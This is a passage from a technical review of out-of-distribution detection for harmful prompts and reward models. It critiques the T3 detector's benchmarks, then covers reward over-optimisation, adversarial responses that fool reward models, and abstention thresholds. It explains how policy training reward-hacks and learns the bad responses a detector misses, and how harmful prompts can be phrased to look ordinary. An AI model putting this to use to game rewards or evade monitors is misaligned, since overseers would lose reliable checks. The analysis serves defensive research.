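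The paper defines FPR95 as a false-alarm rate, but its figures appear to be the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector accepts 95% of safe ones. In a test with 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, T3's result was 4.35%, which is exactly 2 out of 46 and matches no whole number out of 250. In another test, with 600 harmful and 1,500 safe prompts, the result of 22.17% is 133 out of 600. On that reading, T3 does well on OffensEval, missing 2% of the posts, but it wrongly flags 5% of safe prompts rather than 2%.

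Here are the shares missed on six of the test sets, in percent:

| Test set | T3 with SVM | T3 with mixture | Lowest of the other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.0 | 2.5 | 51.7 (Perspective API) |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 10.7 (Perspective API) |
| Civil Comments | 17.2 | 20.8 | 14.1 (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench | 17.3 | 15.8 | 66.5 (PolyGuard) |
| BeaverTails | 87.6 | 78.5 | 72.7 (PolyGuard) |
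| XSTest | 87.6 | 81.4 | 73.8 (Perspective API) |

The results also depend on which prompts arrive together. Recall and coverage compare a prompt with the other prompts under test, and in a benchmark many of those are hateful posts from the same source. They lie close together, so the ball around each one is small and may contain no safe prompts. A single hateful post among ordinary requests would have a much larger ball. When Ganguly and colleagues removed these two measures, the share missed on four test sets rose from under 2% to between 21% and 35%. A live system that checks one prompt at a time may get results closer to the higher figures.

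The definition of FPR95 matters most for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. Ganguly and colleagues report 22.2% on the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench and present it as a large cut in needless refusals. But if the figure is the share of harmful prompts missed, the threshold already fixes needless refusals at about 5% for every system, so the comparison can't show a cut. T3 also had an advantage, because for this test they fitted it to 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts. Even so, Meta's safety model LlamaGuard 3 missed fewer harmful prompts (14.8%). T3's best AUROC was 0.934, barely above DuoGuard's 0.931.

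T3's AUROC on toxic prompts stayed between 0.977 and 0.982 across 14 languages, while DuoGuard's ranged from 0.83 to 0.99. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful text leaves the same geometric trace in every language. However, they describe test sets with harmful prompts in each language but no matching harmless ones, so a detector that flagged all Japanese text would have done equally well on the Japanese part. T3 scored about as high on English as on Japanese, which suggests that the language itself added little to the score. Testing T3 on a few hundred harmless Japanese prompts would show whether it flags Japanese text even when it is harmless.

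### Style and harm

T3's familiar data are instructions written in full sentences to a helpful assistant, while OffensEval and the Davidson set consist of social-media posts. A detector could separate the posts from the instructions by their slang, fragments and insults, without measuring harm. It would then also flag a harmless post about football. Road images with pasted objects pose a similar problem, because a detector can score well by picking up signs of the pasting.

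Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, show how much style can matter in collections like these. They trained probes on language models' hidden states to separate Alpaca or Dolly prompts from harmful ones, with about 99% accuracy. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases did almost as well. The researchers then had another model make the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified most of these rewrites as malicious, so their accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%. When the researchers also rephrased the harmless versions, accuracy on two of the sets recovered to between 83% and 100%.

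T3 works differently from these trained probes, so their percentages do not apply to it. But the collections still differ in phrasing, and any detector can exploit that. T3's results fit this explanation fairly well. It does best on social-media posts and poorly on BeaverTails and XSTest, where the harmful prompts look more like ordinary questions. AdvBench is a partial exception, since its prompts are instructions too and T3 catches more than 80% of them, but it was also one of the sets whose phrasing misled the probes.

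Harmful prompts can be written in familiar language. Every phrase in a request for a polite letter that tricks a pensioner into revealing a bank password could come from a safe prompt. Ganguly and colleagues argue that adversarial prompts are OOD by definition, because they have to depart from natural language to exploit a model. That may be true of strings of odd symbols, but it isn't true of plainly worded requests like this one. Safe prompts can also be unfamiliar, such as a question about a programming language released last week or a pasted page of medieval spelling. T3's near-perfect results on harmful prompts about code and human resources (AUROCs of 0.995 to 0.998) don't separate harm from unfamiliar subject matter, because the safe prompts in those tests came from the general collection. Nobody checked whether T3 would also flag ordinary questions about payroll.

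T3 did well against HILL, an attack that rewrites harmful commands as innocent-looking questions from a student and so should be especially hard for a detector of unusual prompts. Fitted to 1,250 safe Dolly prompts, T3 caught 44 of the 46 HILL prompts while accepting 95% of the safe ones. This is evidence against the simplest version of the style objection, since HILL prompts look nothing like hateful posts. But the test was small, and its safe prompts were general Dolly instructions, not real students' questions in the same form. T3 may have detected the student framing instead of the harm behind it.

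Ganguly and colleagues report another failure, on HH-RLHF, a set of paired chatbot responses. They treated the preferred response in each pair as familiar and the rejected one as unfamiliar, and no method did better than chance. They blame the preferred responses, many of which contain profanity, and conclude that T3 depends on a carefully chosen safe set. That is reasonable, but their appendix lists HH-RLHF as one of the four sources of the safe prompts in the main tests. They recommend using T3 as a fast first filter, with a slower model that reasons about intent for the borderline cases. T3's results support that role better than they support the claim that safety is the same as typicality.

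### Debris does not adapt

Unlike road obstacles, some people who write prompts adapt to being detected. A mattress on a motorway looks the same whether or not the cars have a detector, so an obstacle test can go out of date because roads or cameras change, but not because the obstacles adapt.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on text-message spam, the likelihood ratio had an AUROC of 0.87 and the raw likelihood 0.96, although the ratio usually does better. The ratio relies on the base model predicting unfamiliar text well, as it should when the text is ordinary language. But spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters. Those misspellings are improbable under both models, so much of the signal cancels. Fine-tuning the base model on known spam raised the ratio's AUROC to 1.000, but that works only as long as new spam resembles the old.

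T3's approach is attractive because it requires no guess about what attackers will write next. Filters that do guess can fail badly. When Wang and colleagues trained their probes on one collection of harmful prompts and tested them on two others, the probes caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts. But the obvious way to try to evade a detector of unusual text is to sound ordinary, and people can try again after each refusal, learning a little about the threshold each time. HILL's prompts come from a paper published before T3, so T3's result on them shows only how it handles people who had never encountered it.

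Users who aren't trying to fool the detector also adapt. Someone whose strange but harmless request gets refused will probably reword it, and people generally change how they write to chatbots as they learn what works. As a result, the 40,000 prompts that define "typical" will slowly become less typical.

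## Detecting where a reward model is unreliable

Training pushes a policy to raise its reward model's score, so the policy adapts to the reward model within a single run, much faster than the weeks or months that people who write prompts take to adapt to a filter. A detector of unreliable rewards therefore has to work on responses produced by a search for high scores. The detector did poorly even in the earliest tests, which were much easier than this.

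### An early baseline

In 2023, LeVine and colleagues translated the prompts, the summaries, or both, and ran them through one small reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The calibration error below is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten groups of comparisons, sorted by confidence. The last column shows how well a simple detector separated each kind of translated input from the English originals.

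| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | – |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 63% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 73% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 77% |

Translating the summaries did much more damage than translating the prompts. When the researchers corrupted words in the summaries instead, accuracy fell quickly at first while confidence stayed high. Confidence dropped only once the text was badly scrambled. The reward model was therefore most overconfident on near-OOD summaries, where a warning would be most useful. (LeVine and colleagues note that people's original preferences may no longer apply to badly scrambled text, so the far end of that test is hard to interpret.)

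The detector was an energy score like the one for road pixels. If r₀ and r₁ are the reward model's scores for the two responses, it is:

S = −log(exp(r₀) + exp(r₁))

At a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly, it misclassified between 60% and 72% of the other.

Adding 100 to both scores lowers the energy by 100 but changes neither the reward model's confidence nor its training loss. The energy therefore depends on a quantity that training leaves largely undetermined, and better data would not fix this. The energy also fails to separate bad responses from unfamiliar ones, since two poor summaries of an ordinary article should both get low rewards and therefore a high energy. This problem gets worse during policy training, because the energy falls as the policy learns to earn higher rewards, which makes the most heavily optimised responses look the most familiar.

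### Newer reward models

Larger reward models also give high scores to bad responses. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to search for such responses by rewarding it for text that the target reward model scored above average and a second reward model scored very low. Human annotators then compared each result with another response. They judged the attack successful in 100% of cases against a reward model with 27 billion parameters, 83% against one with 70 billion and 79% against one with 340 billion. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter model to text without punctuation.

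Those results came from a deliberate attack. When the same team instead trained a policy for three times the optimal length of time, only about 8% of its responses counted as successful attacks in a simulated test. Many of the others were decent answers with quirks such as excessive formatting.

Accuracy also varies a lot by subject. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) cites benchmark results for Starling-RM-7B, a reward model that picked the better response in 98% of chat comparisons but only 58% of comparisons about code and mathematics. A newer model that Bukharin and colleagues trained in the ordinary way scored 97% on the same benchmark's chat category and 89% on reasoning, but only 61% on the harder chat comparisons.

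### Why responses matter more than prompts

The two responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so anything the prompt adds to both scores cancels out. This may explain why LeVine and colleagues found their reward model fairly insensitive even to completely random prompts.

A more important reason in policy training is that the policy's responses change as it learns, even if the developer chooses prompts close to the reward model's training data.

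Choosing the highest-scoring response tends to select one whose score is too high, even when no response is unfamiliar to the reward model. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus a random error, and that both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit. The error averages zero across all responses, but the highest-scoring of 512 typically scores about 4.3 units above average, and about half of that is error. Policy training takes this selection further because it makes high-scoring kinds of response more common and then searches again among those.

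To measure the damage from optimising against an imperfect reward model, researchers often use a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and train a smaller proxy on its labels. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes how optimising against the proxy first improves the gold score and eventually lowers it. This is reward over-optimisation, which many papers call reward hacking.

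Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested whether the proxy reward model's errors were concentrated in unfamiliar responses. They trained a network to predict the next token in the reward model's training data, and called a response "supported" if the network gave every token a probability above zero. In practice the test needs a small cut-off, because softmax probabilities are never exactly zero. They then paired the policy's responses from all stages of training with the initial policy's responses to the same prompts, and checked whether the proxy ranked each pair as the gold model did. The two models agreed 75.9% of the time for supported responses and 58.1% for unsupported ones. The share of unsupported responses grew as the policy's training continued.

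Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap. Late in training, the proxy probably scores nearly every new response above the old one, so its accuracy would be close to the share of new responses that really are better. That share would fall whenever the policy got worse, whatever the cause.

Dai and colleagues' remedy changes the value that training assigns to each possible next token. If s is the text so far, a is the next token and β is the network that models the training data, the rule is:

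Q(s, a) = Q_min if β(a|s) = 0

The rule gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves the value of supported tokens unchanged. Both proxy and gold scores kept rising with proxies of three sizes, from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Most of the other methods that Dai and colleagues tried, including ensembles of four reward models, still over-optimised. However, the rule doesn't address errors on supported responses, and they point out that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported answer.

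### Ensembles

A developer can train several reward models and check where they disagree, which doesn't require modelling the training data. The policy's reward is then the models' average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of their spread. If three models score a response 2, 2.2 and 5.1, the average is 3.1 and the lowest score is 2, so using the lowest score prevents the third model's high score from raising the reward. None of these rules helps if all three models wrongly give the response about 5.

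How often the reward models in an ensemble make the same mistake depends on what they share. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared ensembles built from one pretrained model with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reports that separate pretraining helped more once a policy optimised against the ensemble, but that all members still shared some failures. *Helping or Herding?* used human preference data and found several real reward hacks that ensembles did not prevent.

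Disagreement between reward models trained from copies of one pretrained model mostly reflects the limited number of preference comparisons, not gaps in what the pretrained model represents. If that model makes length easy to detect and factual accuracy hard, all the reward models are likely to reward length, and more comparisons may not make them disagree. The ensemble that did worse than plain softmax on the road obstacle track may have failed for a similar reason.

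Disagreement is also a poor guide to quality among ordinary responses. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models with different random seeds and measured how their disagreement correlated with a gold score. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary responses, so penalising disagreement there would mostly add noise. It was −0.70 on their adversarial responses, partly because the attack looks for responses that one of the two models scores very low. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* describes an earlier experiment by Gleave and Irving (2022), in which choosing new comparisons by ensemble uncertainty was no better than choosing them at random.

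### Outliers inside the reward model

The Mahalanobis distance, applied earlier to images and prompts, can also measure how unusual a reward model's internal representation of a response is. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that this does not work reliably in an ordinary reward model, where outliers are scattered and often harmless. Their design, InfoRM, changes how the reward model learns.

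InfoRM first compresses a response x into a vector s and then computes the reward from s alone. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, training maximises:

log σ(r_w − r_l) − β Σ KL(p(s|x) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term, where σ is the logistic function, rewards correct rankings. The second, summed over both responses, measures how far the distribution of s is from a standard normal distribution. This penalizes the information s carries, so training pushes the network to drop anything that doesn't help predict preferences.

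Miao and colleagues then fit a normal distribution to the vectors of responses that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning. If those vectors are normally distributed, the squared Mahalanobis distance D² has a known distribution, which gives each new response a p-value. The detector flags responses with p-values below 0.01, so it should flag about 1% of the original policy's own responses. The share of flagged responses stayed low early in training, then rose sharply around when outliers appeared. A developer could use that rise as a signal to stop training.

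The distance D can also be subtracted from the reward, giving r − γD, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. GPT-4 compared responses from Llama 2 7B policies trained with different rewards. On prompts asking for help, the policy trained using InfoRM with the penalty won 59.8% of comparisons and lost 10.9% against one trained on an ordinary reward model. Against one trained on the lowest score from an ensemble, it won 45.5% and lost 16.7%.

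The comparison with the usual safeguard, a KL penalty, was closer. This penalty lowers the reward when the policy's token probabilities move away from their starting values. On prompts that test harmlessness, a Qwen 2.5 7B policy trained with InfoRM alone won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8% against one trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. With the distance penalty added to InfoRM, the policy won 33.9% and lost 27.1%.

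GPT-4 also decided which responses counted as hacked, using a list of known patterns such as excessive caution and repetition. Miao and colleagues found that these responses were consistently outliers across four language models and 15 datasets. But the test can't show whether InfoRM detects hacks that GPT-4 misses, and an automatic judge can miss many. In Bukharin and colleagues' attack on the 70-billion-parameter reward model, annotators counted 83% of attempts as successful, while Llama 405B, acting as judge, counted 24%.

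### Synthetic unfamiliar examples

Outlier exposure improved many road detectors, and a developer can try it on a reward model. Abbas and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to write unfamiliar examples, so they needed no real ones. For subjects far from the familiar data, they generated a few seed examples and used those to prompt for the rest. They froze Starling-RM-7B and trained a single layer on its final internal values to separate chat from code and mathematics. The detector was 94.8% accurate, compared with 95.2% when trained on real examples.

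Starling ranks 98% of chat comparisons correctly, but only 58% of those on code and mathematics. In an equal mix of the two, a perfect detector would reject every code and mathematics comparison and catch 95% of Starling's ranking errors, compared with 56% to 61% for the milder language shifts considered earlier. However, 58% of the comparisons it rejected would have been ranked correctly. For the newer reward model, with accuracies of 97% and 89%, a perfect detector would catch 79% of errors, and 89% of the comparisons it rejected would have been ranked correctly.

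This approach requires the developer to know the weak subject in advance, and telling code from conversation is easy. In two separate tests on harmful responses, Abbas and colleagues held out neighbouring categories of harm. When their classifiers accepted 95% of familiar examples, they missed 56% and 66% of the unfamiliar ones. Training on real unfamiliar examples reduced the miss rates to 22% and 51%. A policy that moves gradually away from familiar responses will reach these near-OOD cases first. Abbas and colleagues leave detecting reward over-optimisation to future work.

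### Penalising novelty in best-of-N

A reward model can also be used to select responses while the policy stays fixed. In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N responses and the system outputs the one with the highest reward. A larger N makes it more likely that the set includes a better response, but also that it includes one the reward model scores too highly.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty for novelty. They train a small network P to reproduce the values in one of the reward model's inner layers, T, on typical responses. P should make larger errors on unusual responses, so the adjusted reward for prompt x and response y is:

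r(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy was Llama 3.2 3B, and P learned only from the policy's own answers to training questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 has harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard has difficult reasoning tasks of many kinds. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
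|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone, at its best N | 79.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Reward alone, N = 512 | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Novelty penalty alone, N = 512 | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |
| Reward minus penalty, N = 512 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, combining the reward model with the penalty turned a loss from extra sampling into a gain. On the other two sets, the penalty worked better alone. So besides correcting occasional bad scores, the penalty favored typical answers, which happened to be right more often than the answers the reward model scored highly.

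In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The solution lacked the final-answer line that the instructions required, which suggests that "typical" here partly means following the format. Following the format is a useful sign of quality on these tests, but it would be less useful for open-ended questions. A preference for typical answers could also hurt on problems that the policy usually gets wrong, because the correct answer would then be unusual.

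A more accurate P was a worse detector because it also reproduced the reward model's values well on unfamiliar responses. Full-sized versions had about half the prediction error of the small ones, but final accuracy was 78–80% with them, compared with 81–82% with the small ones.

### Prediction intervals during training

An interval can show how uncertain a reward is, and training can give uncertain rewards less weight. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply this to GRPO, a common training method that compares several responses to the same prompt. If r is a response's reward, and μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation, GRPO computes an advantage:

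A = (r − μ) / σ

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Pan and colleagues give an example with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A long, repetitive response gets a reward of 20, a useful one gets 8, and the mean of the four rewards is 9. The advantages are +1.66 for the repetitive response and −0.15 for the useful one, so training moves the policy toward the repetitive response and away from the useful one.

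Their reward model predicts a range of quantiles instead of a single score. They adjust the width of the resulting interval on held-out data so that it contains the true rating about 90% of the time. A wider interval means a larger noise variance σ_i² for that response. The new advantage is:

A_i = [σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_i²)] · (r_i − μ) / σ_s

Here σ_s² is the group's variance minus the average noise variance. The fraction in front is close to 1 when a response's interval is narrow and close to 0 when it is wide.

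Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 12 for the repetitive response and 1 for the other three. The repetitive response's advantage falls from 1.66 to about 0.19, so training no longer strongly encourages it. But the useful response's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to about −0.33, because the formula still compares it with a mean that includes the inflated reward of 20. Training therefore still discourages the useful response. If the noise is larger still, σ_s² drops almost to zero and the whole group has nearly no effect on training, which is a kind of abstention.

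Pan and colleagues tested the intervals on three fixed datasets of rated responses. For each method, they kept the half of the test responses with the lowest uncertainty and measured R², the share of variation in the ratings that the reward model explained:

| Half kept | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Least ensemble disagreement | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
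| Narrowest intervals | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

The intervals clearly helped identify more reliable rewards, and ensembles helped much less. The paper's abstract reports less reward hacking, but these experiments include no policy training. Pan and colleagues leave tests during training to future work and warn that a severe distribution shift could make the intervals unreliable. The coverage guarantee requires new responses to come from the same distribution as the held-out data, but policy training changes the distribution of responses.

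### Can caution backfire?

Most of these remedies keep the policy near familiar responses. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (*Pessimism's Paradox*, 2026) report that more caution at an early stage led to more reward hacking later. They first trained Qwen3-14B on a fixed set of preference pairs with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. They trained versions with β, the setting that controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point, at 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38. They then trained each version further against an ensemble of three small reward models while tracking its accuracy on GSM8K.

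Sahoo and colleagues divided the reward and the accuracy by their starting values and added up the damage over all the steps at which the reward was ahead. The total rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. They attribute this to a loss of variety. A cautious policy writes a narrower range of responses, so further training has fewer ways to improve it and quickly exploits the reward models' weak spots.

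The evidence for this is weak. Three results would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six. The variety of the policies' outputs, measured as entropy, was almost identical at all three settings (0.81 to 0.82), and the most cautious policy gained a little entropy in the second phase. The paper's proof sketch also implies that entropy rises with β, the opposite of what the explanation requires. The second phase had its own penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and that penalty also grew with β, so the three runs differed in both phases.

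The damage measure is also odd. For most of training, the reward lagged behind accuracy, which is not over-optimisation by the paper's definition. With the lowest β, the gap swung as far as −3 million, perhaps because the calculation divided by a starting value close to zero. The measure ignores negative gaps, so even a very unstable run can get a low total.

Another of the paper's findings is useful whether or not the paradox is real. The more cautious policies wrote responses closer to the average of the reward models' training data, yet the reward models disagreed about them slightly more (1.80, 2.03 and 2.09). A response can be near the average without resembling anything in the training data. For example, if the data contained only recipes and contracts, a text halfway between the two would be near the average but unlike either. Dai and colleagues make a related point about KL penalties,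 which keep the policy near its starting point. The responses near that point may not be the ones the reward model scores accurately. In their tests, KL penalties failed to prevent over-optimisation at distances from the starting point where their own method still worked.

### Optimising against the detector

Road obstacles don't adapt to the detector, so the kinds it misses don't become more common. A detector that misses 5% of obstacles in a representative test should therefore miss about 5% on similar roads.

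Policy training makes the kinds of bad response that a detector misses more common. Suppose a policy can write 1,000 kinds of bad response that earn high rewards, and a detector catches 950 of them. Training with a penalty for flagged responses discourages those 950, but the other 50 still earn their full reward, so the policy learns to write them more often. Eventually, nearly all the remaining bad responses are ones the detector misses, so its miss rate can rise from 5% to almost 100% without any change to the detector.

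This affects any remedy that puts a detector's score into the reward, and also how to interpret the results. Miao and colleagues report few outliers after training with their distance penalty, but the penalty directly discourages outliers, so this is weak evidence that the hacking has stopped. The drop in the number of responses GPT-4 judged to be hacked is better evidence, because GPT-4's judgments were not part of the reward.

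A developer can keep one detector out of the reward and use it only to decide when to stop training, so that the policy gets no direct training signal from it. A developer who keeps changing the settings until the detector flags nothing may still end up with a policy whose faults it misses. But choosing among a handful of training runs selects for such faults much more weakly than training against the detector for thousands of steps.

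The developer can also repair the reward model. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of their adversarial responses to its training data, each paired with an ordinary response marked as preferred, and retrained it from scratch. After two rounds, the same attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps, although their best performance rose only a little in the simulated test. Adding more adversarial examples made the results worse, probably because they were too similar to one another. The procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

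The attack finds bad responses by looking for disagreement between two reward models. It can miss a bad response that both models score highly, and a policy may still learn to produce that response during training.

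## Choosing when to abstain

Developers have to decide how high a detector's score must be before the system abstains. Even a good detector can let most errors through or reject nearly everything if the threshold is badly chosen. The right threshold depends on how harmful errors and abstentions are and on how common errors are, and developers rarely know either very precisely. A language model's training also partly determines when it abstains.

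### Chow's rule

The standard rule comes from Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs C_e and an abstention costs C_a. If the chance that the answer is wrong is e, answering costs e·C_e on average. Abstaining costs C_a whether or not the answer would have been right. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when:

e·C_e > C_a, or e > C_a / C_e

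If an error is 100 times as bad as abstaining, the system should abstain whenever the chance of error is above 1%. If the fallback is worse, so that an error is only five times as bad as abstaining, the threshold rises to 20%.

The abstention rule requires the true probability of error, which neither an OOD score nor an overconfident network provides. Suppose a wrong answer is 100 times as bad as abstaining, so the system should answer only when the probability of error is below 1%. If a network is right only 90% of the time when it is 99.5% confident, someone who trusts the stated confidence will let it answer, even though the expected loss is 10 times that of abstaining.

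A developer can turn a score into a probability of error by comparing how often that score occurs among wrong answers and among right ones. Call the ratio of the two L, and let π be the share of all answers that are wrong. The system should then abstain when:

L · π/(1 − π) > C_a / (C_e − C_a)

With costs of 1 and 100, the right-hand side is 1/99. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, the system should abstain only when L is above 10, which limits it to scores that are much more common among wrong answers. If one answer in ten is wrong, L only has to be above 0.09, so the system should abstain even on many scores that are more typical of right answers. The best threshold therefore depends heavily on how often answers are wrong, even when the detector and the costs stay the same.

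### Tuning for an unknown threat

The road benchmarks avoid this problem by using the test labels to choose the threshold. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a developer has to choose the threshold without knowing what will go wrong, in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*

Guérin is a co-author of this study too, and its set-up closely follows that of Guérin and colleagues, with the same three datasets of small images, two network architectures and nine threats (new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks). Each of the six networks had four monitors (maximum softmax, energy, Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box), for a total of 24. Each monitor again had to reject the images that its network misclassified.

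For each threat, Dang and colleagues built four sets of pictures for tuning the threshold:

- familiar pictures only;
- familiar pictures and examples of the threat to come;
- familiar pictures and examples of the other eight threats;
- familiar pictures and examples of all nine threats.

They then tested each threshold on separate familiar pictures mixed with new examples of the threat.

At first they chose whichever threshold gave the best F1 score on the tuning set. In 116 of the 864 runs, this threshold was so low that the monitor rejected every test picture. They blame the imbalance between right and wrong predictions in the tuning sets. Suppose 80 of 100 predictions in a tuning set are wrong. A monitor that catches 64 of the 80 and falsely rejects three of the 20 correct ones has an F1 score of 0.87, while one that rejects everything gets 0.89.

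Dang and colleagues tried two solutions. One was to copy examples of the rarer kind until right and wrong predictions were roughly balanced. The other was to replace F1 with the g-mean:

g-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of wrong predictions that the monitor rejects, and specificity is the share of correct ones that it accepts. Rejecting everything makes specificity zero, so the g-mean is also zero. The first monitor in the example has a g-mean of 0.82. Across the experiments, thresholds chosen using balanced F1 caught more errors, while those chosen using the g-mean rejected fewer correct predictions.

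As expected, thresholds did best when tuned only on the threat they were later tested on. Adding the other eight threats to the tuning set made the results worse. With those eight included, leaving out the test threat made no significant difference, because its examples were only a small part of the set.

A developer who can't predict the threat must choose between tuning on familiar data alone and adding a pool of unrelated threats. Dang and colleagues found that the pool helped when they tuned with balanced F1 and hurt when they tuned with the g-mean, so they compared the better version of each option. Tuning on familiar data alone with the g-mean gave better g-means on the test pictures, and the two versions had statistically similar F1 scores. Dang and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the pool out.

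They think the pool fails because its threats are too different from one another. A brightened picture can look very unlike the training data and still get the right label, while an adversarial picture can look ordinary and get the wrong one. Mixing them spreads out the scores of both right and wrong predictions, and the best threshold for the mixture may suit none of the threats in it. A pool of closely related threats might work better. Stand-in outliers improved many road detectors, but those detectors used them to learn a better score rather than to choose a threshold.

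Many papers report results at a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions. In these tests, a threshold tuned with the g-mean scored higher than that one on both F1 and the g-mean, with every tuning set.

These comparisons show which method won more consistently, but not by how much. The g-mean also ignores how bad errors are relative to abstentions. It treats a fall in recall from 90% to 80% the same as an equal fall in specificity, which would be a strange choice if an error were 100 times as bad as an abstention. A developer with even a rough idea of that ratio should minimise expected loss instead.

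Tuning on familiar data works here only because the networks get some familiar pictures wrong, between 7% and 27% depending on the collection. The developer can use those mistakes to see what scores errors receive. LeVine and colleagues' reward model also makes many mistakes on ordinary English comparisons. A detector meant only to spot unfamiliar inputs can't be tuned this way, because familiar data contains no examples of what it should flag.

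### When novel prompts are rare

Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts, 1,000 of which are novel, and its detector catches 950 of them. The number of false alarms depends on what fraction of the other 999,000 prompts the detector flags. In the last column, each alarm carries a penalty of 1 and each unflagged novel prompt a penalty of 100, assuming the model gets all unflagged novel prompts wrong and all familiar prompts right.

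| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | – | 100,000 |
| 70% | 699,300 | 0.14% | 705,250 |
| 2% | 19,980 | 4.5% | 25,930 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 49% | 6,949 |

A rate of 70% is in the range of the error rates LeVine and colleagues got with their energy score on translated text. A rate of 2% matches the headline figure for T3, although that figure probably measures missed prompts instead.

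At a 2% false-alarm rate, more than 95% of the alarms are false, yet the detector cuts the total cost by about three quarters. At these costs, alarms are worth acting on as long as more than 1% of them are real, which is Chow's threshold. Fewer than 1% of alarms are real for the detector with a 70% false-alarm rate, and using it costs seven times as much as having no detector.

The conclusion changes if the model handles most novel prompts correctly. If it gets only 10% of them wrong, the loss is 10,000 without a detector and about 21,400 with the detector that has a 2% false-alarm rate. Language models often cope with mild shifts such as typos, so a developer should estimate how many novel prompts lead to errors before adding a detector that flags them all.

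The table also assumes that the thousandth alarm does no more harm than the first. That may be true when alarms trigger an automatic fallback, but a human reviewer who reads about 22 alarms for every real one may stop reading them carefully.

### Conformal thresholds

A developer who wants a particular false-alarm rate can get it from familiar inputs alone, using a method called conformal prediction. The developer scores n familiar inputs that played no part in building the detector and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm rate of at most α, the threshold is the score in position

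k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 999 inputs and a target of 2%, k is 980. The system flags any new input that scores higher than the 980th.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If a new familiar input comes from the same source as the other 999, it is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 positions in the combined list. Only the top 20 positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 2%. The argument works for any score, however crude, and doesn't assume that the scores follow a bell curve. But a guarantee of 1% requires at least 99 inputs, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list.

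The guarantee applies only to the average false-alarm rate over all familiar inputs. Suppose 95% of a chatbot's familiar prompts are in English, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%, and 5% are in Welsh, with a rate of 20%. The overall rate is about 2%, as intended, but people who write in Welsh get far more refusals. If the chatbot becomes popular in Wales and the Welsh share rises to 30%, the overall rate goes up to nearly 7%. This happens because the mix of prompts no longer resembles the tuning data, even though no new kind of prompt has appeared.

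A low false-alarm rate also doesn't measure how many novel prompts the detector catches. A detector that scored inputs at random would meet the 2% target but catch only 2% of the novel prompts.

The developer can instead use the method to limit missed errors by setting the score threshold low enough to catch 95% of the wrong answers in the tuning data. The guarantee then covers only future wrong answers that resemble those. Wrong answers to an entirely new kind of prompt may not resemble them, and these are the prompts that novelty detection is meant to catch. Policy training causes the same problem for Pan and colleagues' reward intervals. Recalibrating on recent data helps with gradual change, but someone has to keep checking which recent answers were wrong.

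### How scoring teaches a model to guess

Language models can also abstain without a separate detector, by writing "I don't know". How unsure a model has to be before it does this depends largely on which responses were rewarded in training, since no one sets a numerical threshold.

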